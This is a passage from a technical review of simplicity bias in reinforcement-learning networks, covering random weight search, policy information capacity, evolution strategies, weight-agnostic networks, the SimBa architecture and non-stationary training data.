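| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 90 | 96.1 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −123.3 | −149.2 | −139.4 | −200.0 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76.0 | −81.4 | −73.8 | −81.5 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −939.5 | −813.8 | −969.3 |

At least one network solved continuous MountainCar, but at most about one in a thousand did. None of the architectures solved the last three tasks. A linear network came closest, scoring −120.2 on MountainCar, while the best network on Pendulum was far from the threshold.

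A bias input adds a constant to a unit's weighted sum and is unrelated to simplicity bias. Removing these inputs generally raised the share of high-scoring networks, especially in the two MountainCar tasks, although the best Acrobot scores were slightly higher with them. Oller and colleagues found this surprising. Symmetry is a likely reason in CartPole. Reversing the sign of every observation gives the mirror image of the situation, which calls for the opposite push. In a tanh network without bias inputs, this reversal also flips the sign of every output, so the network picks the opposite action. Such a network therefore cannot follow the policy "always push left". Excluding some of the simplest policies probably makes good ones more common in CartPole.

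Oller and colleagues trace the method to Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio, who used it in 2001 to show that some popular benchmarks for recurrent networks were trivial. They interpret their own CartPole result the same way. On this view, a high success rate for random weights reflects how easy the task is and does not necessarily reveal anything general about neural networks.

### Policy information capacity

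Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, condensed the results of random weight guessing into a single number. Policy information capacity (PIC) is the mutual information between the weights Θ and the return R:

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E_θ[H(R | Θ = θ)].

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large if returns vary widely across random networks and episodes. The second term, which is subtracted, measures the variation that remains when the weights are fixed. That variation comes from chance in the environment or the policy. PIC is therefore high if the choice of weights largely determines the return. The team expected tasks with high PIC to be easier to learn.

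PIC alone is not enough to tell whether good policies are common or rare. Suppose each network always gets the same return, either 0 or 1. PIC is 1 bit if half of all random networks succeed, and about 0.011 bits if either one in a thousand or 999 in a thousand succeed.

A second measure, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the best possible return and η sets how quickly the probability falls as the return decreases. The measure therefore gives more weight to high returns.

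The team tested both measures, PIC and POIC, on 12 control tasks. They combined different network sizes, weight distributions and bias-input settings into 56 variants, drew 1,000 sets of weights for each and ran every network for 1,000 episodes. They estimated how easy each task was by averaging the scores of various trained RL algorithms. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with this average, and PIC had a weaker one. The team also calculated an easiness score from the returns of random networks, but its correlation with the score from trained algorithms was only 0.14. Twelve tasks are a small sample, but the low correlation suggests that the average performance of random weights is a poor predictor of the results of RL training.

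Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested the measures on tasks whose order of difficulty they knew. A simulated robot arm had to reach a random target. It had either one link, of 1.00 or 1.65 metres, or two links with a combined length of 1.65 metres. "Dense" rewards increased as the arm approached the target, while "sparse" rewards depended only on whether the arm reached it. Training with a standard RL algorithm confirmed that the task was easiest with the short one-link arm and hardest with the two-link arm, and that dense rewards made learning easier. With sparse rewards, the algorithm could not solve the two-link task without an additional technique.

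The team then drew 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers of 32 units for each task. Higher values in the table should mean easier tasks.

| Rewards | Arm | PIC | POIC (thousandths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | One link, 1.00 m | 4.005 | 2.628 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.105 |
| Dense | Two links | 4.200 | 0.725 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.00 m | 0.085 | 1.958 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 1.197 |
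| Sparse | Two links | 0.046 | 0.946 |

Both measures rank the arms correctly when rewards are sparse. With dense rewards, PIC reverses the order completely, and POIC ranks the longer one-link arm as easier than the shorter one. POIC also rates the two-link task as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones. Plots of the random networks' scores did better, correctly showing that the two-link arm is harder than the one-link arms and that sparse rewards are harder than dense ones, but they could not separate the two one-link arms.

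Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that good weights are too rare in these tasks for random sampling to find them, a point they credit to Schmidhuber and his co-authors. If so, the measures describe differences among bad policies. Changing the network or the weight distribution did not remove the errors. Furuta and colleagues had named dependence on the weight distribution as their biggest limitation, because training may soon move the weights outside the region this distribution covers.

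### What untrained policies do

A random policy's score is a poor guide to how it behaves. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) found that untrained agents in a simple continuous space tend to move in nearly straight lines at first. They do this because a smooth network chooses similar actions in nearby states.

The proof makes three assumptions about the agent and its environment. Each step moves the agent by less than a distance δ. The action changes by at most L_π for each unit of distance between states. A unit of change in the action changes the next state by at most L_a, and the environment does not magnify existing differences between states. If the first action is c, then after t steps

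|(s_t − s₀) − ct| ≤ ½ δ L_a L_π t².

For example, with δ = 0.1, L_a = 1 and L_π = 0.1, the agent moves at most 1 unit from its start in ten steps and ends within 0.5 units of the straight-line prediction. After 20 steps the bound is 2 units, which is also the farthest the agent could have moved, so it is no longer very informative. In simulations, networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units produced roughly straight paths.

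Drawing new weights at every step instead made the agent wander diffusively. In theory, its long-run distribution has a heavy tail, so it occasionally gets very far from the origin. In a test with a narrow hallway through a barrier, agents with fixed weights often missed the opening, while agents with constantly changing weights got through, but slowly. Adamczyk got better exploration by using fixed weights first and changing ones later. The straight paths therefore come from using one smooth function throughout the episode. This is a bias towards simple trajectories, but smoothness is not the same as having a short description, and the result depends on an environment with smooth dynamics.

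*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct evidence of a bias towards simple policies. The team randomly changed the weights of convolutional networks that played Atari video games. In some games, the resulting policies tended to take one particular action whatever was on the screen, which is about as simple as a policy can be. Agents that always do the same thing rarely come across a reward. The team solved this problem with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from a fixed set of inputs. This made the policies more sensitive to small changes in the image, which weakened the bias towards constant policies and improved learning. The bias therefore depended on the architecture.

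*Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues, 2026) explains that distinct behaviours are hard to count because small differences accumulate over an episode, so two policies that choose almost identical actions can reach very different states. An earlier method by Tenedini and colleagues selected varied policies by comparing their actions, and it often discarded rare policies that performed well. The newer method compares the states that policies visit and keeps more of these rare, high-performing policies.

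### Searches that learn from their samples

Several well-known methods also use random weights but sample new ones close to those that have already worked. Evolution strategies, as Salimans and colleagues use the term, start from a weight vector θ and add Gaussian noise ε_i to make n variants. Each variant plays an episode with return F_i, and the update is

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σ F_i ε_i,

where σ is the size of the noise and α is the step size. The weights move towards variants that did well and away from those that did badly. With 1,440 parallel workers, the method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. After an hour of training on Atari, it did better than A3C, a standard RL algorithm, on 23 games and worse on 28.

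In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht simplified the approach further. Their policies are linear, so each action is a weighted sum of the observations. Starting with all weights at zero, the algorithm picks random directions in weight space and tries a small step both ways along each. It then moves the weights according to the differences in return. The team also scaled the update by the spread of the returns, normalised the observations and ignored the least promising directions.

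The method was tested on six locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The best variant for each task reached a set score after an average of 100 episodes for a swimmer, about 2,000 for a one-legged hopper, 24,000 for a two-legged walker and 142,600 for the humanoid. The humanoid's linear policies eventually earned over 11,500 points, the highest published reward at the time. Over 100 random seeds, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except the walker, where it succeeded 20% of the time.

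The search also found some peculiar policies, including humanoids that hopped on one leg or walked backwards. Because the humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it has not fallen, standing still for 1,000 steps is worth almost 5,000 points. The search found policies that stood still so often that Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training. The bonus is enough to explain this simple behaviour, without any bias in the weights.

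Genetic algorithms keep a population of networks instead of a single weight vector. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a version with 1,000 networks per generation on 13 Atari games, using networks with over four million weights. The best networks in each generation become parents, and each new network is a copy of a parent with Gaussian noise added to its weights. The single best network also survives unchanged. The control was pure random search, which used about the same amount of computation to draw every network independently and report the best.

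The table gives scores for five of the games. DQN is a standard RL algorithm that learns the value of each action, and ES stands for evolution strategies.

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
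| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

Random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since DQN saw only a fifth as many frames and A3C's scores come from episodes with different starting positions. The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, and the difference was significant on nine.

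One of the randomly drawn networks played Frostbite surprisingly well. In this game, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving rows of ice and then enters it. The network took 17 actions to build the igloo, went straight inside and did the same on the next level. Its median score was 3,170 over 200 episodes with varied starts, so its success did not depend on one lucky sequence of moves. Such et al. conclude that many good policies lie in or near the region from which they drew the initial weights. They also suggest that some Atari games are easier than they seem from the scores of leading algorithms.

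Only the random-search results directly measure how common good policies are. The other methods change the distribution they sample from, so their success can't be converted into a share of weight space. Suppose a policy has 20 weights and earns one point for each weight with the correct sign. Perfect policies occupy 2^(−20), or about one millionth, of weight space, so random guessing would take about a million attempts. A search that flips one sign at a time and keeps the improvements needs at most 20 flips, because each corrected sign raises the reward.

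For this reason, Oller and colleagues object to calling methods like that of Mania and colleagues "random search" and suggest "randomized search" instead. Evolution strategies have some connection with volume because they maximise the average return of weights sampled around θ, which should favour broad regions of good weights over narrow ones. But this preference applies only near the current weights, which may be far from where the search began.

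### Networks that work with almost any weight

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for architectures instead of weights. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested each architecture with six values of that weight between −2 and 2. The search began with sparse networks without hidden units, then added units and connections or changed a unit's activation function, choosing from ten options such as a sine, a step or a ReLU. It ranked networks by their average return over the six weights and, in 80% of cases, also by how few connections they had.

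The team compared the best architectures with ordinary ones from earlier research. The three tasks were swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving a racing car. Each number is the average return over 100 trials.

| Task | Architecture | Separate random weights | One shared random weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
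| Swing-up | Evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Swing-up | Ordinary | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking | Evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking | Ordinary | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Racing | Evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Racing | Ordinary | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

The evolved networks can do something useful on all three tasks when every connection shares one random weight, but they fail when each connection gets its own random weight. Gaier and Ha explain that the exact size of the weights matters little, but that the weights need to be consistent, especially in sign. So even in these architectures, good policies are rare if we draw each weight separately, as is usual.

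The information about how to do the task has moved from the weights into the architecture. Choosing one of six shared weights takes fewer than three bits, while choosing one of ten activation functions takes more than three bits for every unit, and the pattern of connections takes more. The search used the task's rewards to make all these choices. In the coding-theorem bound, the architecture is part of the map, so a map with an evolved architecture already contains much of the solution. The networks are small and have short descriptions, but this is not evidence that random weights tend to produce simple policies, because the ranking deliberately favoured networks with few connections.

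### Easy tasks, small networks or simplicity bias

Good policies may be common among random networks simply because the task is easy. To check this, we need to know what share of all possible policies are good. Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Bad-Policy Density*, define a suitable measure for tasks with finitely many states and actions: the share of all deterministic policies whose value from the starting state is no higher than a threshold τ. The share with a value above τ is then the baseline for random networks. If random networks exceed τ much more often than this baseline, the map from weights to policies must favour good policies. The baseline is hard to calculate for large tasks, and Abel and colleagues prove that computing the measure exactly is NP-hard.

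A simplicity bias makes a task easier only if the simple policies that the network tends to produce are also good ones. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of eight squares and earns a reward only if it goes right on every square. One of the 2^8 = 256 deterministic policies succeeds, so the baseline success rate is 1/256. Suppose also that the agent is the perceptron from Mingard and colleagues' proof, that its input is the square's number in binary, from 000 to 111, and that an output of 0 means "right". The proof gives the function "always 0" a probability of 2^(−3), or 1/8, so random weights succeed 32 times as often as the baseline. If an output of 1 means "right" instead, random weights never succeed, because the inputs on the first square are all zero and the perceptron outputs 0. "Always right" is equally simple in both cases.

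Random weights can also succeed often when a network is small, because its policies can differ in only a few ways. The linear CartPole network has eight weights, but its action depends only on the sign of one weighted sum of four observations. Multiplying that sum by a positive number doesn't change the action, so random guessing only has to find a good direction in four dimensions. A random direction has a 1 in 16 chance of having the right signs, so a success rate of just over 3% is unsurprising if a controller needs only those signs and roughly the right proportions.

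This explanation does not work for the Atari networks, which have four million weights. Nobody has calculated the baseline for Atari, so those results could reflect easy games, a bias in the map, or both. Linear policies succeed on MuJoCo, which suggests that its tasks do not require complex controllers. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that the benchmarks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk.

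A direct test would record each sampled policy's complexity and frequency, as well as its return. On the 4 × 4 grid with four actions, for example, an experimenter could draw a million random networks and record the action each one takes in all 16 states. If all 4.3 billion policies were equally likely, only about 116 pairs of networks would share a policy. Many more matching pairs would show that some policies are more likely than others. The experimenter could then compress the tables of actions to see whether the common policies are also the simple ones. Comparing simple and complex policies with the same return would separate the effect of simplicity from that of the task, and repeating the experiment with larger networks would test the effect of size.

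A policy's complexity has to be measured from its behaviour rather than from the length of the description of its weights. Such and colleagues store each evolved network as a list of the random seeds that generated its weights and mutations, which takes up 8,000 to 50,000 times less space than the weights themselves. A network found by pure random search can be stored as a single seed, even if its behaviour has no pattern. Recording trajectories as well as actions would also help, because Fraschini and colleagues show that nearly identical actions can lead to different outcomes.

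None of the experiments on controllers described here recorded both the complexity of each policy and how often it appears. The Boolean experiment recorded both quantities, but it involved no environment or return. The average score in *SimBa* does not show how often each policy appears. The closest test outside neural networks comes from evolving computer programs, many of which behave identically. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) measured the complexity of each behaviour and the number of programs that produce it. Fewer programs produced complex behaviours, and evolution had more difficulty finding them. Simple behaviours were common and often served as stepping stones to others.

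## SimBa: a simplicity score for deep reinforcement-learning networks

Experiments with random controllers estimate how common good policies are before training. *SimBa* instead uses untrained networks to predict how well an architecture will do after training. It gives each architecture a simplicity score based on random weights and compares the score with trained agents' returns. The score measures simplicity bias as a property of the prior over functions, where a simple function is a smooth one.

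Most of the experiments use actor-critic algorithms, which train two networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic takes an observation and an action and estimates the reward that will follow. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the finished agent needs only the actor.

### How the score works

The SimBa team adapted the frequency measure from *Neural Redshift*. For each architecture, they:

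1. Draw random weights from the distribution used to start training.
2. Feed the network pairs of numbers between −100 and 100, on a grid of 300 × 300 = 90,000 points. The network gives one number for each point, so the results form a greyscale picture.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies to fine detail.
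4. Calculate the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave.
5. Take the inverse of this average, so that smoother functions get higher values.
6. Repeat for 100 random initialisations and average the results.

If A(k) is the strength of the waves with frequency k, the complexity of a function f is

c(f) = Σ k A(k) / Σ A(k),

and the architecture's score is

s = (1/100) Σ 1/c(f_θᵢ),

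where θᵢ is the i-th random draw of the weights. For example, a function with strength 3 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 9 has complexity (3 + 9)/4 = 3, so it contributes 1/3 to the average.

Because the score averages the inverses of complexity, very simple functions have a large influence on it, and an architecture can score high even if many of its networks compute complex functions. Suppose half of an architecture's random networks have complexity 1 and half have complexity 10. Its score is 0.55, higher than the 0.5 of an architecture whose networks all have complexity 2.

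SimBa defines simplicity bias by the complexity of the functions that training finds. But it measures randomly initialized networks instead, because architectures are hard to compare after convergence in RL, where the data keep changing as the agent learns. The justification is research on classifiers, in which the complexity of untrained networks predicted that of trained ones. The score therefore assumes that the same relationship holds in RL, which is part of what we would like to know.

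### The architecture and its results

SimBa starts by normalising each number in the observation. It subtracts the running mean of that number and divides by its running standard deviation, so that no input dominates merely because of its units. A linear layer then feeds a series of residual blocks, each of which computes

x + MLP(LayerNorm(x)).

Here MLP is a small network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If its output is zero, x passes through unchanged, so the signal has a linear path through all the blocks. The network applies a final layer normalisation before the output.

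The main tests used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the policy for some randomness as well as for its return. The agents controlled simulated humanoids and dogs in seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum return is about 1,000. Compared with a plain network, residual connections raised the average return by about 50 points and layer normalisation by about 150. All of SimBa's parts together raised it by about 550. Residual connections and layer normalisation each raised the simplicity score too, and combining them raised it further.

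The team then varied the size of the networks from 0.1 million to 17 million weights on the three humanoid tasks. Returns fell as plain networks grew but rose as SimBa networks grew. SimBa also improved two other algorithms on the humanoid and dog tasks, DDPG by 480 points and TD-MPC2 by 170.

The advantage tended to be greater when the observation contained more numbers, although the size of the gain varied a lot between tasks:

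| Task | Numbers in observation | SAC | SAC with SimBa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finger Spin | 9 | 815 | 779 |
| Cheetah Run | 17 | 716 | 815 |
| Humanoid Run | 67 | 117 | 182 |
| Quadruped Run | 78 | 117 | 884 |
| Dog Run | 223 | 37 | 545 |

The team suggests that simplicity bias prevents overfitting when there are many inputs. The score cannot test this directly because it is computed with only two inputs to every network, whereas a critic for the dog tasks has 261 (223 observations and 38 action values).

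### Does simplicity cause the gain?

The broadest evidence for a link between simplicity score and return is a comparison of 12 architectures with about 4.5 million weights each. The correlation was 0.54, which would fall just short of significance at the 5% level even if the architectures were independent, and eight of them were variants of SimBa with parts added or removed. Among the architectures with running input normalisation, the correlation was 0.79.

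The team separated out this group because input normalisation does not fit the pattern. Removing it from SimBa raised the simplicity score but greatly reduced returns. The team says this is because evenly spaced inputs don't reflect the uneven, changing observations that the normalisation is meant to handle. The range of the grid may also matter. Without input normalisation, an input near 100 sends a large signal along the linear path, while layer normalisation keeps each block's contribution small. The non-linear parts then have little effect, which could make the network look simpler than it is on ordinary observations. Under either explanation, the 550-point gain depends on a component that lowers the simplicity score.

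The other components also make optimisation more stable, which could explain the gains even if simplicity plays no part. Some of the same researchers focused on stability in SimBa's successor, SimbaV2. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the sizes of the original SimBa's weights, internal signals and gradients fluctuated widely during training. SimbaV2 rescales most weights to a fixed length after every update and does the same to the internal signals. It also rescales rewards and trains the critic to predict a distribution of returns instead of a single number.

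Across 57 control tasks, SimbaV2 had an average normalised score of 0.892, compared with 0.780 for SimBa. On five difficult humanoid tasks, SimBa stopped improving as its critic grew, while SimbaV2 continued to improve. Changing the critic's loss back to ordinary squared error reduced SimbaV2's score to 0.846, and removing reward scaling reduced it to 0.852. Neither change obviously affects the smoothness of the randomly initialised network, so at least part of the improvement over SimBa probably comes from easier optimisation.

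*XQC* (2025) makes a more specific case for this explanation. It studies the curvature of the critic's loss, or how quickly the slope changes in different directions in weight space. When curvature varies widely between directions, a step small enough for the sharply curved directions makes little progress in the others. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics from a batch of examples, made the curvature far more even than layer normalisation did. A loss based on predicting a distribution of returns also helped.

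However, SimBa's own tests only partly support the stability explanation. Plain networks developed many inactive units and very large internal signals, both of which are associated with losing the ability to learn, while SimBa mostly avoided these problems. But removing SimBa's components one at a time lowered returns without making either problem much worse, so the two problems cannot account for what each component contributes.

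An architecture with a high score can also stop improving as it gets larger. In *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) enlarged SimBa networks further under SAC and DDPG, and performance fell. Performance improved with size when they removed many of the connections, using a fixed random selection in the actor and a selection that changed during training in the critic. Teney and colleagues found that width does not affect the simplicity bias of other networks. If the same is true of SimBa, its initial simplicity cannot explain why widening the network helps at one size and hurts at another.

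### The actor and the critic

Making SimBa's critic wider or deeper generally improved performance, while enlarging the actor tended to reduce it. The default critic has two blocks of width 512, and the default actor has one block of width 128. The SimBa paper suggests that the actor may have a simpler function to learn.

This matters because a simple critic does not imply a simple policy. Suppose an agent has two actions, a = −1 and a = 1, and the critic's estimate is

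Q(s, a) = h(s) + d(s) × a.

The better action is 1 if d(s) is positive and −1 if it is negative, so h(s) doesn't affect the choice. If h is complicated but d is always positive, the critic is complex but the best policy is always to choose 1. If h is constant and d is tiny but often changes sign, the critic is almost flat but the best policy often switches between 1 and −1.

Several other studies find that the critic's design matters more than the actor's. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that removing normalisation from the critic severely reduced performance on two tasks, whereas adding it to the actor did not help. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) enlarged an actor to as many as 106 million weights while keeping the critic the same size. Training still worked, but performance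 did not improve much. *WarpSAC* (2026) uses an actor 128 units wide and a critic 256 units wide.

The actor's architecture still matters. Ma and colleagues tested the actor and critic separately on Dog Run and Humanoid Run. Layer normalisation helped actors even at the default size, and large actors needed both normalisation and residual connections. Replacing ReLU units with ELU units, which output smoothly decreasing negative values where ReLU units output zero, made actors significantly worse but helped the encoder, a separate network that turns observations into internal features. A single simplicity score for an architecture may therefore be inadequate even within one agent.

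SimBa therefore provides only indirect evidence that random weights tend to produce simple policies. With random weights, its blocks give smoother functions in both the actor and the critic, but its scaling gains come mainly from the critic, which estimates rewards and does not choose the finished agent's actions. A more direct test would compare the complexity of trained actors while holding the critic fixed.

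### Critics that need complex functions

Some value functions are complex even when the environment has short rules. In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) constructed an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the reward equals the state. Each of two actions determines the next state through a function whose graph is made of straight segments with ten bends. The value of a state depends on where the agent can go over many steps, and applying these functions repeatedly produces many more bends. The value function gained more high-frequency detail as it included rewards further in the future.

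A plain network with four layers of 400 units failed to capture this detail after 400 passes through the data. It failed even when trained directly on the correct values, so errors in the critic's own targets were not the cause. A 12-layer network did no better, but the four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 passes. The cause was spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first. This simplicity bias arises during training, whereas SimBa's score measures the simplicity bias of networks with random weights.

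Yang and colleagues replaced the first layer with sine units, which compute sin(Wx + b) from weights W, inputs x and offsets b. The new network fitted the values after 400 passes. On eight domains from the DeepMind Control Suite, SAC performed better with the new network than with the plain one on the complex tasks, and equally well on the simpler ones. Sine units in the critic alone worked as well as sine units in both the actor and the critic, but they brought almost no benefit in the actor alone.

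Sine units, designed to learn complex functions faster, and SimBa, designed to favour simple ones, both improved on plain networks in Quadruped Run. Better returns alone are therefore weak evidence that simplicity was the reason for SimBa's improvement.

The sine critics also show the problem with measuring only random weights. The best setting for Quadruped Run started with very small weights in the sine layer. With SimBa's two inputs, even an input of 100 would typically change a unit's argument by only about 0.016 radians. The layer's output would barely change across SimBa's grid, so the untrained critic would probably get a high simplicity score.

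Training then changes the frequencies considerably. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many wavelengths each sine unit covered over the agent's data. In three control tasks, the units ended with similar, much higher frequencies whatever their initial frequencies. They attribute most of this change to growth in the weights. Initial simplicity clearly did not predict what training found here, at least in the first layer. SimBa uses ReLU units and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so its critics may change less.

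The same study helps settle a disagreement about why sine units work. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) used small initial weights to favour low frequencies, whereas Yang and colleagues credited high frequencies. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that both designs produced high frequencies after training. These critics learned faster, but the agents coped less well than ReLU agents when the team added noise to their observations. Weight decay partly corrected this weakness. Complexity can therefore help a critic on familiar observations, even though a simpler critic may do better when those observations change slightly.

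Measuring trained functions on realistic inputs would avoid some of these problems. Teney and colleagues do this for supervised networks by following the output along straight lines between training examples and adding up its rises and falls. They found that complexity increased during training. The equivalent for *SimBa* would be to measure trained actors and critics along lines between observations the agents encountered.

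*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar measure, which uses polynomials to describe a network's outputs along paths between data points. A function counts as simple if low-degree polynomials can describe it well enough. The paper also turns the measure into a training penalty, which improved generalisation in tasks that included RL. This result is better causal evidence than a correlation between architectures because the penalty acts on simplicity without changing the architecture, although it could also help by making optimisation easier.

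## Agents trained on shifting data

Measuring a network's prior is not enough to predict what an RL agent will learn. The posterior-sampling assumption compares trained networks with random ones that fit the same fixed dataset, but an RL agent's data change throughout training, partly because of what the agent has already learned. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for research on the problem, points out that ordinary RL is non-stationary even if the task never changes.

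### Why the data keep shifting

The agent's own policy determines which data it sees. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a random policy at the start of training reaches only states close to where the episode begins. As the policy improves, the agent reaches new states further away. The training set S in the posterior P(f)/P(S) therefore depends on the functions found earlier in training.

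The targets move as well. In value-based RL, a network such as SimBa's critic estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Most algorithms train it by bootstrapping, which means that they build the target partly from the network's own earlier estimates:

y = r + γ max_a′ Q_old(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If r = 0, γ = 0.9 and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, the target is 9. If that estimate later rises to 20, the target for the same experience becomes 18, as if a classifier's label had changed during training.

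Exploration is another obstacle, because an agent cannot be rewarded for behaviour it never tries. Suppose an agent gets a reward only if it sets ten on/off switches correctly. Random choices succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts, so an agent that makes 100 random attempts has about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once. If it never succeeds, every policy it has tried has the same return, and training on reward cannot favour the correct policy, however simple it is. An importance-weighted posterior for RL can correct for which policy collected each episode, but not for the absence of successful episodes.

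Two agents can learn different policies from the same data. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one agent learned by playing Atari games while a second, with the same architecture, learned only from the data the first one generated. The passive agent generally failed to learn the games adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less so for other actions. A likely reason is that an active agent will try an action it overrates and can then correct its estimate, whereas a passive agent cannot try actions itself.

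### Lasting effects of early data

Igl and colleagues first studied image classification because in RL it is hard to vary the order of the data without also changing what the agent explores. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs. For the first 1,000 epochs they used an altered training set that gradually became normal, and for the last 1,500 they used the normal one. In one version, they started with few images and added more. In another, they started with wrong labels and gradually corrected them. The third version was like the second, but they also redrew the remaining wrong labels every epoch.

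| Early training data | Final training error (%) | Final test error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.17 | 14.8 |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20 | 19.2 |
| Growing set of images | 0.18 | 23.4 |

All four networks had the same architecture, finished training on the same data and fitted it almost perfectly. Yet the early data raised the test error by up to 8.6 points, and 1,500 epochs of normal training did not remove the difference. If training behaved like posterior sampling, we would expect the networks to have similar test errors.

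Igl and colleagues suggest that networks reuse features they have already learned if these are good enough, instead of learning better ones. To test this, they trained networks on altered data for 700 epochs, then on normal data for another 800. They measured how useful the early features were by retraining only the last layer on normal data. Early features that gave about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, while those that gave about 60% did much more. If the networks had lost the ability to learn, the least useful features should have done at least as much harm as the more useful ones.

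A new network trained only to copy a damaged network's answers on the training images reached normal test accuracy. ITER, a method from the same study, applies this idea to RL by periodically training a new network to imitate the current agent and continuing with the new one. It improved average scores on unseen levels of several video games. In one game, Climber, it raised scores on new levels but not on the training levels, so agents with equally good training scores generalised differently depending on their history. Part of the gain could come from the copying itself, which can improve test accuracy even when the data never change.

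The damage may also depend on the optimiser's settings. Igl and colleagues used a constant learning rate, as is common in RL. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, studied the effective learning rate, which is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. If the weights grow during training, the same update changes the network less. They trained image networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. When they kept the size of the weights constant and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, the networks reached the same test accuracy regardless of how much data they started with.

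On Atari, when agents made few updates per step of play, raising the learning rate repeatedly usually gave about the same final score as lowering it once. With more frequent updates, the repeated raises helped in some games but made training unstable in others. Raising the rate ten times early on and then keeping it low gave large, consistent improvements. The order of the data therefore matters less with some training setups than with others, much as Das and colleagues found for the scale of a classifier's initial weights.

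### When simpler value functions do worse

Bootstrapping can also make a value network simpler in a way that harms it. The network's last hidden layer describes each combination of state and action by a list of numbers, called features, and the output is a weighted sum of them. Collecting these lists gives a matrix Φ. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, measure how strongly the features vary along each of d independent directions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the effective rank, the smallest number of directions that account for 99% of the total:

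srank_δ(Φ) = min{k : (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ}, with δ = 0.01.

For example, a matrix with singular values 90, 9, 0.6 and 0.4 has an exact rank of 4 but an effective rank of 2.

The team trained networks with 512 features on fixed records of Atari play. After an initial period, the effective rank of these features fell, often to between 20 and 100, and scores generally fell with it. Using four times as much data did not prevent the decline. When agents collected their own data, more updates per step made the rank fall earlier. In a small gridworld where the team could calculate the correct values, the features became steadily worse at representing those values.

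Two further tests suggest that the rank fell because the network was trained on bootstrapped targets, which come from its own estimates. The rank still fell when the team gave the network new random weights at the start of every round of fitting, but not when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns that actually followed.

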